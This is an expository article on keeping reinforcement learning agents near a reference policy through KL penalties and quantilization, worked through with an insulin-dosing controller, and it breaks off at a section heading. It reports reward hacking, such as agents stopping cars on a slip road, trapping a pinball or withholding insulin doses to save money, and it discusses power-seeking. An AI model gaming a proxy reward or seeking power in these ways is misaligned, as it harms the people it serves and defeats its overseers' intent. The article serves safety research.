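# Keeping an agent's actions close to a reference policy with KL penalties, and the limits of doing so

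## Two ways for an agent to stay with what is familiar

Reinforcement learning trains decision-making software, called the agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting its behaviour to raise the score, called the reward. Designers can rarely express everything they want as a number, so the reward usually only approximates their wishes, and an agent that pursues it hard enough tends to find ways of earning it that nobody had in mind. A common precaution is to pick a known pattern of behaviour, the reference policy (many authors call it the base policy), and penalize the agent for acting differently. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. How much protection the penalty gives depends on what exactly it keeps the agent close to.

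### An insulin controller and its reward

People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, the hormone that regulates blood glucose, and some wear a device that supplies part of what they need. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm works out a dose, and a pump delivers it. Most commercial devices use fairly simple control formulas, but researchers have also trained reinforcement learning agents on simulated patients to choose the dose. Most of the terms needed here come from the version of this task studied in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022).

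The agent chooses its actions based on the *state*, which consists of nine glucose readings from the past four hours and estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate is still active in the body. The *action* is the next dose of background insulin. A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. The simulated device acts every three minutes, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. At each step the agent receives a reward, which is highest when glucose is near the middle of the healthy range and drops more steeply for low glucose than for high, because low glucose is the more immediate danger. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

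An agent could in principle exploit even this medically sensible reward by driving the virtual patient's glucose to an impossible value, which would end the run. The reward is the negative of a risk score, so each further minute of simulation lowers the agent's total reward. To remove the incentive to end runs early, Emerson and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for leaving the physiologically feasible range.

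In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked with an insulin controller whose reward was deliberately flawed. The true reward was a standard measure of the patient's health risk, but the agent optimized a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the true one, that gave priority to saving money on insulin. Which reward is the proxy depends on whose aims count. In an earlier experiment on the same simulator, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) took the side of a patient short of money, with health risk as the proxy and total cost as the true reward. Their larger models lowered the risk further than smaller ones did, but gave so much more insulin that the treatment cost more even after counting the hospital visits it avoided.

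### Why optimizing a proxy goes wrong

A proxy is usually a reasonable choice at first. Designers imagine a range of ordinary behaviour and pick a quantity that rises, within that range, when things go well. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. In a simulated motorway, average speed meets this definition because faster traffic means shorter journeys when people drive normally.

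The definition doesn't limit how far the two rewards may differ in states the reference policy rarely visits, and an optimizer searches those states too. In a motorway simulation by Pan and colleagues, small models controlling a car on the slip road learned to merge, which slowed the main traffic slightly. Larger models learned to stop the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because nobody on the main road had to brake, but the people on the slip road were stuck there. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

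Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks. With five of them, more capable agents earned lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly, at a model size where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. The other four proxies did not have this effect. The harmful proxies were not obvious in advance, since most of them were positively correlated with the true reward. Good behaviour in a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that a stronger agent with the same reward will behave well.

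Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe the general danger as high reward gained through "novel unintended strategies". The danger's novelty suggests that designers who cannot repair the reward can at least keep the agent near behaviour they already know, where the proxy still tracks what they want. However, this rules out the best policies along with the worst. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a weak reference policy limits how well the agent performs, while loosening the constraint lets the agent exploit the proxy again.

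### Familiar actions and familiar states

An agent can stay close to what is known in two ways. *Action-space familiarity* means choosing roughly as the reference policy would in each situation. The agent can also aim for *state-space familiarity*, using any actions that keep the world in conditions that the data already cover or that the reference would itself bring about. The two usually go together, since ordinary actions tend to keep conditions ordinary, but the insulin controller shows how they can differ.

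Suppose the reference controller's doses vary a little from one moment to the next, and the agent always chooses doses at the low end of that range to save money. No single dose looks unusual. But a device that acts every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day, and every shortfall pushes glucose in the same direction. In simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy only slightly biased towards smaller doses took glucose far outside the healthy range, so familiar actions led to an unfamiliar state.

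A controller might withhold one dose and give a double dose three minutes later. If the reference policy never does either, both actions depart completely from it, but the patient would hardly be affected. Emerson and colleagues approximate insulin activity as falling linearly to zero over four hours. Under that approximation, delaying one dose by three minutes changes its contribution by a little over 1%. A rule about actions would therefore forbid the manoeuvre even though a rule about glucose levels would allow it.

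Both rules are used in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try things out. The agent tends to overestimate the value of unrecorded actions. One standard remedy, described in the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is to keep the agent's distribution over actions close to that of the policy that produced the recordings. In *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024) relax this constraint by letting the agent take an unrecorded action as long as it leads to a recorded state, which makes sense wherever several actions lead to the same state. They prove that in a deterministic world the resulting policy is never worse than one confined to recorded pairs of state and action.

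However, that theorem takes the reward as given. If the reward is wrong, an agent with more freedom to score well also has more freedom to exploit the error, so the theorem does not show that state-space familiarity is the safer rule when the reward is only a proxy.

Comparing actions also takes less information than comparing states. It requires only the probabilities that the agent and the reference assign to actions in the current state, whereas comparing states requires knowing or estimating where actions lead. Hepburn and colleagues have to work out which states the agent can reach from which others, and Laidlaw and colleagues train an additional network to estimate how the agent's visits to states differ from the reference's. This extra work helps explain why action-space penalties are more common.

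The usefulness of comparing actions seems to vary a great deal from task to task. Pan and colleagues tested whether it could detect misbehaving models. They measured how far a suspect model's choices departed from those of a smaller model that people had checked, in the states that the suspect model reached. They then calculated how often this distance was greater for a misbehaving model than for an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. With one measure of distance, the result was about 89% in one of the traffic tasks and 45%, no better than chance, in a simulated pandemic.

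For a chatbot writing a single reply, keeping to familiar choices is the same as keeping to familiar states. The state is the text so far, each action adds to it, and only one sequence of actions can produce any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this equivalence for KL divergence, and expect the two to differ once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools.

### KL divergence and its direction

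To say how far an agent's choices are from the reference's, one needs a distance between probability distributions. The KL divergence starts from a ratio. For each possible action, divide the agent's probability by the reference's and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it. For two distributions P and Q, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the standard formula:

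$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_{x}P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret it in terms of an observer who watches the actions without knowing whether the agent or the reference is producing them. If the agent is producing them, the divergence is how much evidence of this the observer should expect to collect.

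Suppose the insulin controller has two actions, giving the usual dose and withholding it. The reference policy gives the dose with probability 0.9 and withholds it with probability 0.1, while the agent does each with probability 0.5. The log-ratio is ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.588, for giving the dose and ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.609, for withholding it. The KL divergence of the agent's policy from the reference is the average of these two values weighted by the agent's probabilities, which is 0.511 nats.

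The order of the two distributions matters. If the averaging uses the reference's probabilities instead, with the ratios turned over, the same example comes to 0.368 nats. The gap becomes dramatic as the reference's probability of withholding a dose shrinks and the agent goes on doing it half the time:

| Reference's probability of withholding | KL(agent ‖ reference), nats | KL(reference ‖ agent), nats |
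|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.685 |
| 0.000001 | 6.21 | 0.693 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.693 |

KL(agent ‖ reference) grows without limit as the reference becomes less likely to take an action the agent favours, and it is infinite if the reference never takes that action. With the opposite order, KL(reference ‖ agent), the penalty for withholding half the patient's doses levels off at a modest 0.693, however rarely the reference withholds one. The first order is clearly better for caution about new behaviour.

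KL(agent ‖ reference) penalizes the agent lightly for dropping options the reference used, but heavily for adding new ones. An agent that always gives the usual dose, and so drops an option the reference used a tenth of the time, incurs a penalty of only 0.105 nats. KL(reference ‖ agent) would be infinite for the same omission.

Machine learning papers call KL(agent ‖ reference) the reverse KL and the other order the forward KL, and they often choose between them for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that one can estimate the reverse KL from the agent's own samples, which suits an agent that learns by acting. The paper itself uses the forward KL because its data come from a fixed reference. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which trains language models on mathematics, the reverse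 KL worked better, probably because the forward KL kept the model's outputs more varied than the task required.

The calculation so far covers one decision. To compare whole policies, *Catastrophic Goodhart* computes the divergence between the two action distributions in each state the agent visits, then averages the results. Small divergences add up when summed over a trajectory instead. At 0.01 nats per dose, the insulin controller accumulates 4.8 nats in a day. Because each comparison is with what the reference would do in the same state, a KL penalty on actions keeps the agent to actions that are familiar for that state, however unfamiliar the state itself is. A dangerously high glucose level adds nothing to the penalty as long as the next dose is one the reference might have given at that level.

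### Where the reference comes from, and whom it copies

Some reference policies come from demonstrations. Designers record a person or an existing system at work and train a model to predict the next action, a procedure called behavioural cloning. Laidlaw and colleagues cloned a standard mathematical model of human driving for their motorway task, and a conventional control formula rather than a doctor's decisions for their insulin task.

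With language models, the reference is also a language model. Developers train a model to predict text, most of it written by people, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers before applying reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies the fine-tuned model as the usual reference and describes it as fluent, able to follow instructions and trained to produce reasonable replies. Staying near the reference also has a statistical benefit, because it keeps the agent's outputs similar to those used to train the reward model, the learned scorer that supplies the proxy reward.

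The reference can also be an earlier version of the agent. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) anchors a language model to a moving average of its past policies. Such methods mainly keep training stable. A reference that follows the agent slows the agent's movement but doesn't limit how far the agent can eventually go, so it offers much less assurance than a fixed reference.

When the reference is a copy, it is important to distinguish it from the original. Cohen and colleagues call the original the *trusted policy*, which is the actual behaviour, usually human, that designers would be content to see. They assume only that the people concerned would not cause the particular disasters the designers fear, not that those people are wise or skilled. The reference is a model of those people, and a KL penalty keeps the agent close to that model.

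An agent can stay close to a model of people without staying close to the people. Cohen and colleagues show this with a two-action example, which also applies to insulin doses. Suppose a nurse never withholds a dose, but a model trained on her records gives withholding a probability of 0.5%. KL(nurse ‖ model) is about 0.005 nats, so the model is an excellent copy by the usual standard. If the agent matches the model exactly, its penalty is zero. But KL(agent ‖ nurse) is infinite, because the agent withholds about one dose in 200 and the nurse never withholds any.

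## Quantilization, or choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

Quantilization is one of the simplest rules for limiting how far an agent may depart from its reference policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agent ranks the reference's actions by proxy reward, keeps the best fraction q of them, and picks one of those at random. If the reference is a model of what people do, the agent behaves like a compromise between a person and a maximizer, according to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*. The proxy reward steers the agent towards better actions than people usually take, and the reference makes bizarre ones unlikely.

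The fraction q refers to probability, not the number of actions, so an action that the reference takes half the time fills half the ranking. Let D(a) be the probability that the reference takes action a. A q-quantilizer works down the ranking from the highest proxy reward, giving each action a probability of D(a)/q, until the probabilities add up to one. The last action it reaches gets whatever probability remains, and all lower actions get none. At q = 1, the agent imitates the reference. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the reference sometimes takes.

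Suppose the reference takes an ordinary action with probability 0.90, a good one with probability 0.0999, and an exploit, which scores well for reasons the designers did not foresee, with probability 0.0001. The proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 10. A maximizer takes the exploit every time. The good action and the exploit together make up the top tenth of the reference, so a 10% quantilizer drops the ordinary action and multiplies the other two probabilities by ten. It takes the good action 99.9% of the time and the exploit 0.1% of the time.

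Now let the exploit carry a hidden cost of 100, which makes its true reward −90, and let the proxy be accurate about the other two actions. The choice of q then has these effects:

| q | Good action | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 9.99% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 19.98% | 0.02% | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.01 | 1.91 |
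| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 2.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 10% | 2.80 | −7.20 |
| 0.0001 (maximizer) | 0% | 100% | 10.00 | −90.00 |

In the table, the proxy reward keeps rising as q falls, but the true reward peaks at q = 0.1. At that point the agent has already dropped all the ordinary actions, so lowering q further only shifts probability from the good action to the exploit.

### Taylor's guarantee and why no other rule improves on it

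By construction, a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning the amount by which the proxy overstates its value, and suppose for now that this is never negative. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives Taylor's guarantee, with Q for the quantilizer's probabilities:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

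The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the reference's, which is 10 times for a 10% quantilizer and 100 times for a 1% quantilizer. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly or what kind of harm to look for. In the three-action example, the expected cost reaches the bound, rising from 0.01 under the reference to 0.1 under the 10% quantilizer, because the only costly action also has the highest proxy reward. If the only costly actions were near the bottom of the ranking, the quantilizer would avoid them and have a lower expected cost than the reference.

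Taylor also proved that no other rule earns more expected proxy reward than quantilization while keeping the agent's expected harm within 1/q times the reference's, whatever the hidden harms turn out to be. To guarantee that limit without knowing which actions are harmful, the agent must not make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does. Otherwise, all the harm might lie on that one action, and the agent would exceed the limit. With every action capped this way, the agent earns the most proxy reward by doing what a quantilizer does, which is to take the highest-reward action as often as its cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

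Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives short proofs of both results and shows a problem with the many algorithms that combine imitation with optimization by adding the two scores and choosing the action with the highest sum. If such an agent chooses among 100,000 possible doses, all equally likely under the reference, it makes the chosen dose 100,000 times as likely as before. This ratio grows with the number of possible actions, and in a true continuum there is no limit on how much hidden harm the agent can cause. The random choice is therefore essential to quantilization, since it keeps the agent from always taking a single action whose proxy score might be badly wrong.

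The optimality theorem identifies the best rule for designers who know only how much harm the reference's behaviour does on average. Designers who know more, for instance that certain actions are harmless or that a person will review the plan before the agent carries it out, may be able to do better.

The theorem also leaves q open. If the reference's expected hidden cost is k, a quantilizer can promise an average true reward of at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. In the three-action example, one can work out which q gives the best promise for each value of k:

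- If k is below 0.0008, the best choice is the maximizer.
- For k between 0.0008 and 0.1008, it is the 10% quantilizer.
- Above 0.1008, the agent should just imitate the reference.

The middle range is wide because the example contains an action that is fairly common and clearly better than average. Without such an action, lowering q adds little proxy reward while the possible harm keeps growing, so imitation usually gives the better guarantee. Designers rarely know k, so in practice they would choose q partly by guesswork.

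### When ordinary behaviour has hidden benefits

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are always harmful. Carey drops this assumption in the *robust reward problem*, where the true reward is the sum of an explicit reward (the proxy) and an implicit reward (whatever the designers failed to write down). The implicit reward can be anything within some range, as long as its average over the demonstrations that make up the reference is at least −k. The reasoning is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should at least demonstrate it. The agent must choose the strategy with the highest true reward in the worst case that this condition allows.

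| Range of the implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Limited benefits, unlimited harms | Quantilization |
| Limited harms, unlimited benefits | Maximizing or imitating, whichever promises more |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitating |

Taylor's original setting has no hidden benefits. Carey extends it to hidden benefits of at most c and finds that the quantilizer's guarantee then falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c for a 10% quantilizer. The guarantee falls because a hidden benefit amounts to a cost of failing to provide it. The reference also incurs that cost whenever it does something else, and the 10% quantilizer may multiply it by ten.

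A change to the three-action example shows how bad this can be. The ordinary action now has a hidden benefit of 1 and the good action has a hidden penalty of 9, while the exploit is still as harmless as it looks. Under the reference, the two hidden effects nearly cancel, so its demonstrations seem satisfactory, with an average true reward of about 1.1. The 10% quantilizer drops the ordinary action and takes the supposedly good action nearly every time, which gives it an average true reward of about −7.

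Suppose instead that hidden harms can't exceed 5, while hidden benefits can be any size. The maximizer is then guaranteed at least 10 − 5 = 5. The 10% quantilizer is guaranteed only about −3, because both of the actions it still takes could carry the full harm of 5 while a hidden benefit in the ordinary action offsets that harm under the reference policy. The quantilizer therefore faces the same possible harm as the maximizer and gets less proxy reward. More generally, Carey's proof expresses any strategy's worst case as a weighted average of the guarantees for maximizing and imitating, so no compromise between them can guarantee more than the better of the two.

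If harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the reference policy gives any guarantee. Any other agent must take some action more often than the reference does and another less often. The first action could be so harmful, and the second so beneficial, that their effects cancel out under the reference but add up to net harm under the agent.

This objection is more serious for some jobs than others. An agent that recommends titles for a report probably isn't giving up an enormous unseen benefit by avoiding mediocre ones. But if an agent acts in the world for years, its ordinary actions may have large, distant consequences, good and bad, that the proxy omits, and quantilizing could amplify the bad ones while discarding the good. Taylor herself found, as MIRI acknowledges, that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.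 Operators could watch for lost benefits and add them to the proxy reward, but this works only if they notice the loss in time.

### What the reference has to supply

Even with one-sided costs, a bound of ten times the reference's expected cost is reassuring only if that cost is small. In the three-action example, raising the exploit's hidden cost from 100 to 10,000 lowers the average true reward from about 1.09 to 0.10 for imitation and from 1.91 to about −8 for the 10% quantilizer. The reference still has only a one-in-10,000 chance of taking the exploit, so an overseer who watched it for a few hundred decisions would probably see nothing wrong.

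The bound on a quantilizer's expected harm also depends on the harm the reference policy itself would do, which can exceed the harm done by the people it copies. The model of a nurse described earlier gives withholding a dose a probability of 0.5%, although the nurse never does it. If the proxy rewards saving insulin, a 10% quantilizer built on that model withholds 5% of doses, and a 0.5% quantilizer withholds all of them. A bound of ten times the nurse's own rate would wrongly predict that the 10% quantilizer never withholds a dose.

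Quantilization also needs the useful actions to be reasonably common under the reference policy. Suppose the good action in the example were as rare as the exploit, with a probability of 0.0001, and the ordinary action had the remaining probability. A 10% quantilizer would then take the good action only 0.1% of the time. For the agent to take it half the time, q would have to be 0.0002, and the agent would take the exploit the other half. The method can separate excellent actions from exploits only by how common they are under the reference, so it cannot safely produce actions that are both very good and very unusual.

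An accurate reference can leave little to choose from. If a person nearly always responds to a situation in the same way, a good model of that person gives one action almost all the probability, and the top tenth of the reference is that same action. Designers could widen the choice by asking what the person would do under slightly different circumstances, such as after seeing the options in another order. However, some changes of circumstance also change which action is right, so the added variety can do harm.

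Quantilizing also takes more computation as the top fraction q gets smaller. The obvious method is to draw many actions from the reference policy, score them all, and choose at random among the best. On average, the agent must draw 1/q actions to find one in the top fraction q. That is only 10 actions when q is 10%, but when q is one in a million, the agent must predict the results of about a million actions for each decision.

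### Choosing again and again

Taylor's theorems concern a single choice, but most agents make many. A 10% quantilizer can make an action up to 10 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. When an agent quantilizes each step separately, these factors multiply, so ten successive choices can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^10 times as likely.

A large ratio need not be dangerous. In the three-action example, ten exploits in a row have a probability of 10^−40 under the reference, and quantilizing all ten choices raises this only to 10^−30. The danger comes from plans made up entirely of common steps. Suppose an agent's reference presses the ten digits on a keypad with equal probability, and a ten-digit code opens a drug cabinet. The reference has one chance in ten billion of entering the code. But each correct digit accounts for a tenth of the reference's choices, so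 if opening the cabinet scores highest on the proxy and the agent looks far enough ahead, a 10% quantilizer enters the code with certainty.

The same thing can happen without any secret code. The insulin controller's reference gives the usual dose 90% of the time and withholds it 10% of the time. If the proxy rewards saving money, withholding makes up the top tenth of the reference distribution, so a 10% quantilizer applied to each dose withholds every one. Each decision stays within the tenfold bound, but after 480 decisions the patient has gone a whole day without background insulin.

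The harm from a missed insulin dose depends on which other doses are missed. The reference policy misses about 48 doses a day, scattered among the rest, which may have little effect on the body, but missing 480 in a row could be fatal. If each missed dose did a fixed amount of harm regardless of the others, ten times as many would do ten times the damage, and the bound would still hold under repetition. Long-term plans generally work because their steps build on each other, so designers cannot simply assume that hidden harms add up separately. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the unsolved problems of quantilizers.

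The agent can avoid the multiplication by quantilizing whole plans. It draws plans from the reference, ranks them by their total predicted reward, and picks at random from the top tenth. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference, however many steps it has. If the reference decides on each of the day's 480 insulin doses independently, it withholds 48 on an average day and about 60 on the tenth of days with the fewest doses given. A quantilizer that chooses among whole days therefore withholds about twelve more doses than the reference does. A day with no background insulin has a probability of 10^−480 under the reference, and the quantilizer can raise it no higher than 10^−479.

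The controller could also keep to an overall factor of ten by dividing it equally among the steps, but it would save far less than by choosing among whole days. Over 480 doses, the action at each step could become only about 0.5% more likely than under the reference, and the controller would save roughly a quarter of one dose per day.

When the world responds to the agent's actions, the agent has to choose among policies, which are rules for reacting to whatever happens, instead of fixed lists of actions. Another variant caps how much more often the agent visits each state than the reference would. Either way, the protection covers only one choice at a time. If a controller quantilizes afresh each day and can make any action up to ten times as likely as the reference does, it can make a week's sequence of actions up to ten million times as likely. Choosing less often keeps the total down,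 but the agent must then judge much longer plans in advance, possibly with an inaccurate model of the world.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks whose proxy rewards could be exploited. In a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must climb out of a valley to reach a finish line, the true reward was for finishing quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, the true reward was for staying up and moving forward, and the proxy was the average forward lean at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true reward included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

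The reference data were recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 recordings), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). Carey ranked the recordings by proxy reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a network to imitate them. This is closer to quantilizing whole policies than single actions, because each recording is ranked as a whole. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy reward.

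The maximizing agent earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward in all three tasks. The Mountain Car agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the Hopper agent leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks, including the two where no theorem guaranteed it.

The results were much weaker against plain imitation than against the maximizing agents. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true for the maximizing agents but true for the imitator only in Hopper. The clear success came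 in Hopper even though Taylor's guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, the one task with purely one-sided hidden costs.

One reason may be that the trained agents were not exact quantilizers. Carey notes that they learned only from samples of the reference and only approximated the distribution they were supposed to follow. A small q makes both problems worse, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. In Hopper, the agent also moved each joint by the average of the movements its network predicted. The average of two demonstrated movements can be one that nobody demonstrated, and the 1/q bound doesn't cover such an action. The experiments suggest that imitating the better demonstrations is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but they are only a loose test of the theorems.

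It remains unclear how to build a true quantilizer with modern training methods. In a reply to a reader's comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, the respondent called quantilizers a cool idea and said that how to train them is an open problem. The *Quantilization* topic page on the forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than something anyone could build in practice.

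### Whether the fraction or the reference provides the safety

Work on power-seeking gives reason to doubt that choosing from the top tenth of actions is safe just because it stops short of the very best, although quantilization is sometimes presented as making an agent less ambitious in this way. In that work, an agent seeks power when it moves towards situations that keep many options open, for example by staying alive or gaining resources. The concern is that seeking power helps with almost any goal and could bring a capable agent into conflict with people.

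Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that this tendency extends well beyond maximizers. They call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its goal leads it to prefer the first set, swapping the values of some outcomes would make it prefer the second. They prove that, for any goal, a retargetable procedure prefers the second set under at least half of the rearrangements of outcome values that produce a preference, and under a larger share when there are more ways to redirect it.

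A simple illustration is a version of Pac-Man with three possible endings. Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and eventually reach either a cherry or an apple. A maximizer that values the three endings differently stays alive under two thirds of the possible rankings, because those rankings put a fruit first. An agent that ignores its goal and picks an ending uniformly at random also survives two thirds of the time, but only because two of the three endings require staying alive.

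A quantilizer whose reference is uniform over the three endings lies between these agents. With q = 1/3 it always picks its favourite ending, as the maximizer does. With q = 2/3 it picks at random between its two favourites, so it survives half the time if death is one of them and always if death comes last. Its chance of survival, averaged over the six possible rankings, is again two thirds. The average is the same for every q, because the reference gives each ending the same probability and the average gives each ranking the same weight. If 99 out of 100 endings required the agent to take control of some resource, a quantilizer with a uniform reference and a randomly shuffled goal would take control 99% of the time, whatever its q.

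The result is different when the reference rarely seeks power. If the reference does so with total probability p, a quantilizer with fraction q does so with probability at most p/q under any proxy reward. For example, if the reference seizes control one time in a million, a 10% quantilizer does so at most one time in 100,000. The protection comes from the reference, and a smaller q weakens it. When p is less than half of q, no goal can make the agent more likely than not to seek power, so the agent is not retargetable in that direction and the theorem doesn't apply.

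A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on what the people behind the reference normally do. Few of them try to seize control of a country, but many earn money, seek promotion and collect useful contacts. A quantilizer could safely be far more acquisitive than the average person only if the most acquisitive tenth of their behaviour is acceptable. Normal behaviour also matters for an old objection to agents that aim for merely good results, which is that such an agent might build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this as long as handing decisions to a maximizer would be bizarre by the standards of its reference. That seems a fair assumption for a model of a nurse, but it is less clearly true for a model of a software engineer, who may run optimization programs several times a day.

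## What a KL penalty does and what it guarantees

Quantilization caps how much more likely the agent may make any single action. A KL penalty has no such cap. It charges the agent for its average departure from the reference policy and lets it depart wherever the proxy reward covers the charge. With π for the agent's policy, π₀ for the reference and r for the proxy reward, the agent maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

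The penalty subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. A high β keeps the agent close to the reference, and at β = 0 the agent just maximizes the proxy reward.

### The best policy under a penalty

The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form. Multiply the reference's probability of each action by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one:

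$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that r(a) equals β log(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, by finding the policy at which moving a little probability from one action to another no longer increases the objective. At that policy, an action's reward minus β times its log-ratio is the same for all actions.

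Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each action, and the optimal policy is the posterior. β sets how far the reward is trusted as evidence. They focus mainly on language models, which without a penalty tend to repeat the single highest-scoring text. That would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, and the penalty prevents it by preserving the variety of the original model. This interpretation does not imply that the penalty protects against a wrong reward, because the update treats a mistaken reward as evidence like any other.

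The three-action example shows what happens then. Its proxy rewards are 1 for the ordinary action, 2 for the good one and 10 for the exploit, whose true reward is −90. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following (the figures are direct calculations, not results from a paper):

| β | Ordinary action | Good action | Exploit | KL, nats | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
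| Reference | 90.0% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.06% | 0.003 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 83.8% | 15.3% | 0.8% | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 45.4% | 13.7% | 41% | 3.13 | −36.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 9.21 | −89.98 |

The probability of the good action never exceeds 18% at any β, because when the penalty is weak enough to favour it strongly over the ordinary action, the policy already chooses the exploit most of the time. No β raises the average true reward above the reference's by even 0.0001, whereas the 10% quantilizer raised it to 1.91. The example is unfavourable to the penalty because the exploit's proxy reward is so much higher than that of the other actions, but designers most need protection from exploits of this kind.

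### Why the change is so abrupt

When β falls from 2 to 0.5, the exploit goes from rare to nearly certain. Comparing two actions at a time, as *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does for image generators, shows why. Under the optimal policy, the odds between two actions equal their odds under the reference multiplied by exp(the difference in reward/β).

In the example, the reference's odds are 9,000 to 1 in favour of the ordinary action over the exploit, and the exploit's reward is higher by 9. The multiplier is therefore exp(9/β), which is about 90 at β = 2, about 8,100 at β = 1 and about 66 million at β = 0.5. Halving β squares the multiplier. The resulting odds still favour the ordinary action by about 100 to 1 at β = 2, are nearly even at β = 1, and favour the exploit by about 7,300 to 1 at β = 0.5.

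The two actions become equally likely when β equals the reward difference divided by the logarithm of the reference's odds, here 9/9.1, or about 0.99. To set β safely above this value, designers would have to know how much the proxy overrates the worst exploit and how unlikely that exploit is under the reference policy. They usually know neither, so a β that looks cautious in testing can be too low once the agent finds a higher-scoring exploit.

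*Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models language-model training with an unreliable checker of answers, finds that any positive KL penalty weight β keeps the share of bad answers below 100%. As β shrinks, though, that share can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

A trained network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy that the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when this is the case and β is small, training tends towards a policy that produces only a few high-reward outputs. With β this small, almost any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the reference, so the penalty can fail even to preserve variety.

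For an agent that makes a series of decisions, the same formula applies in each state, with the action's long-run value in place of its immediate reward. That value has to include the KL penalties the agent will incur later as well as the rewards it will receive. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives this version of the formula.

### A price or a budget

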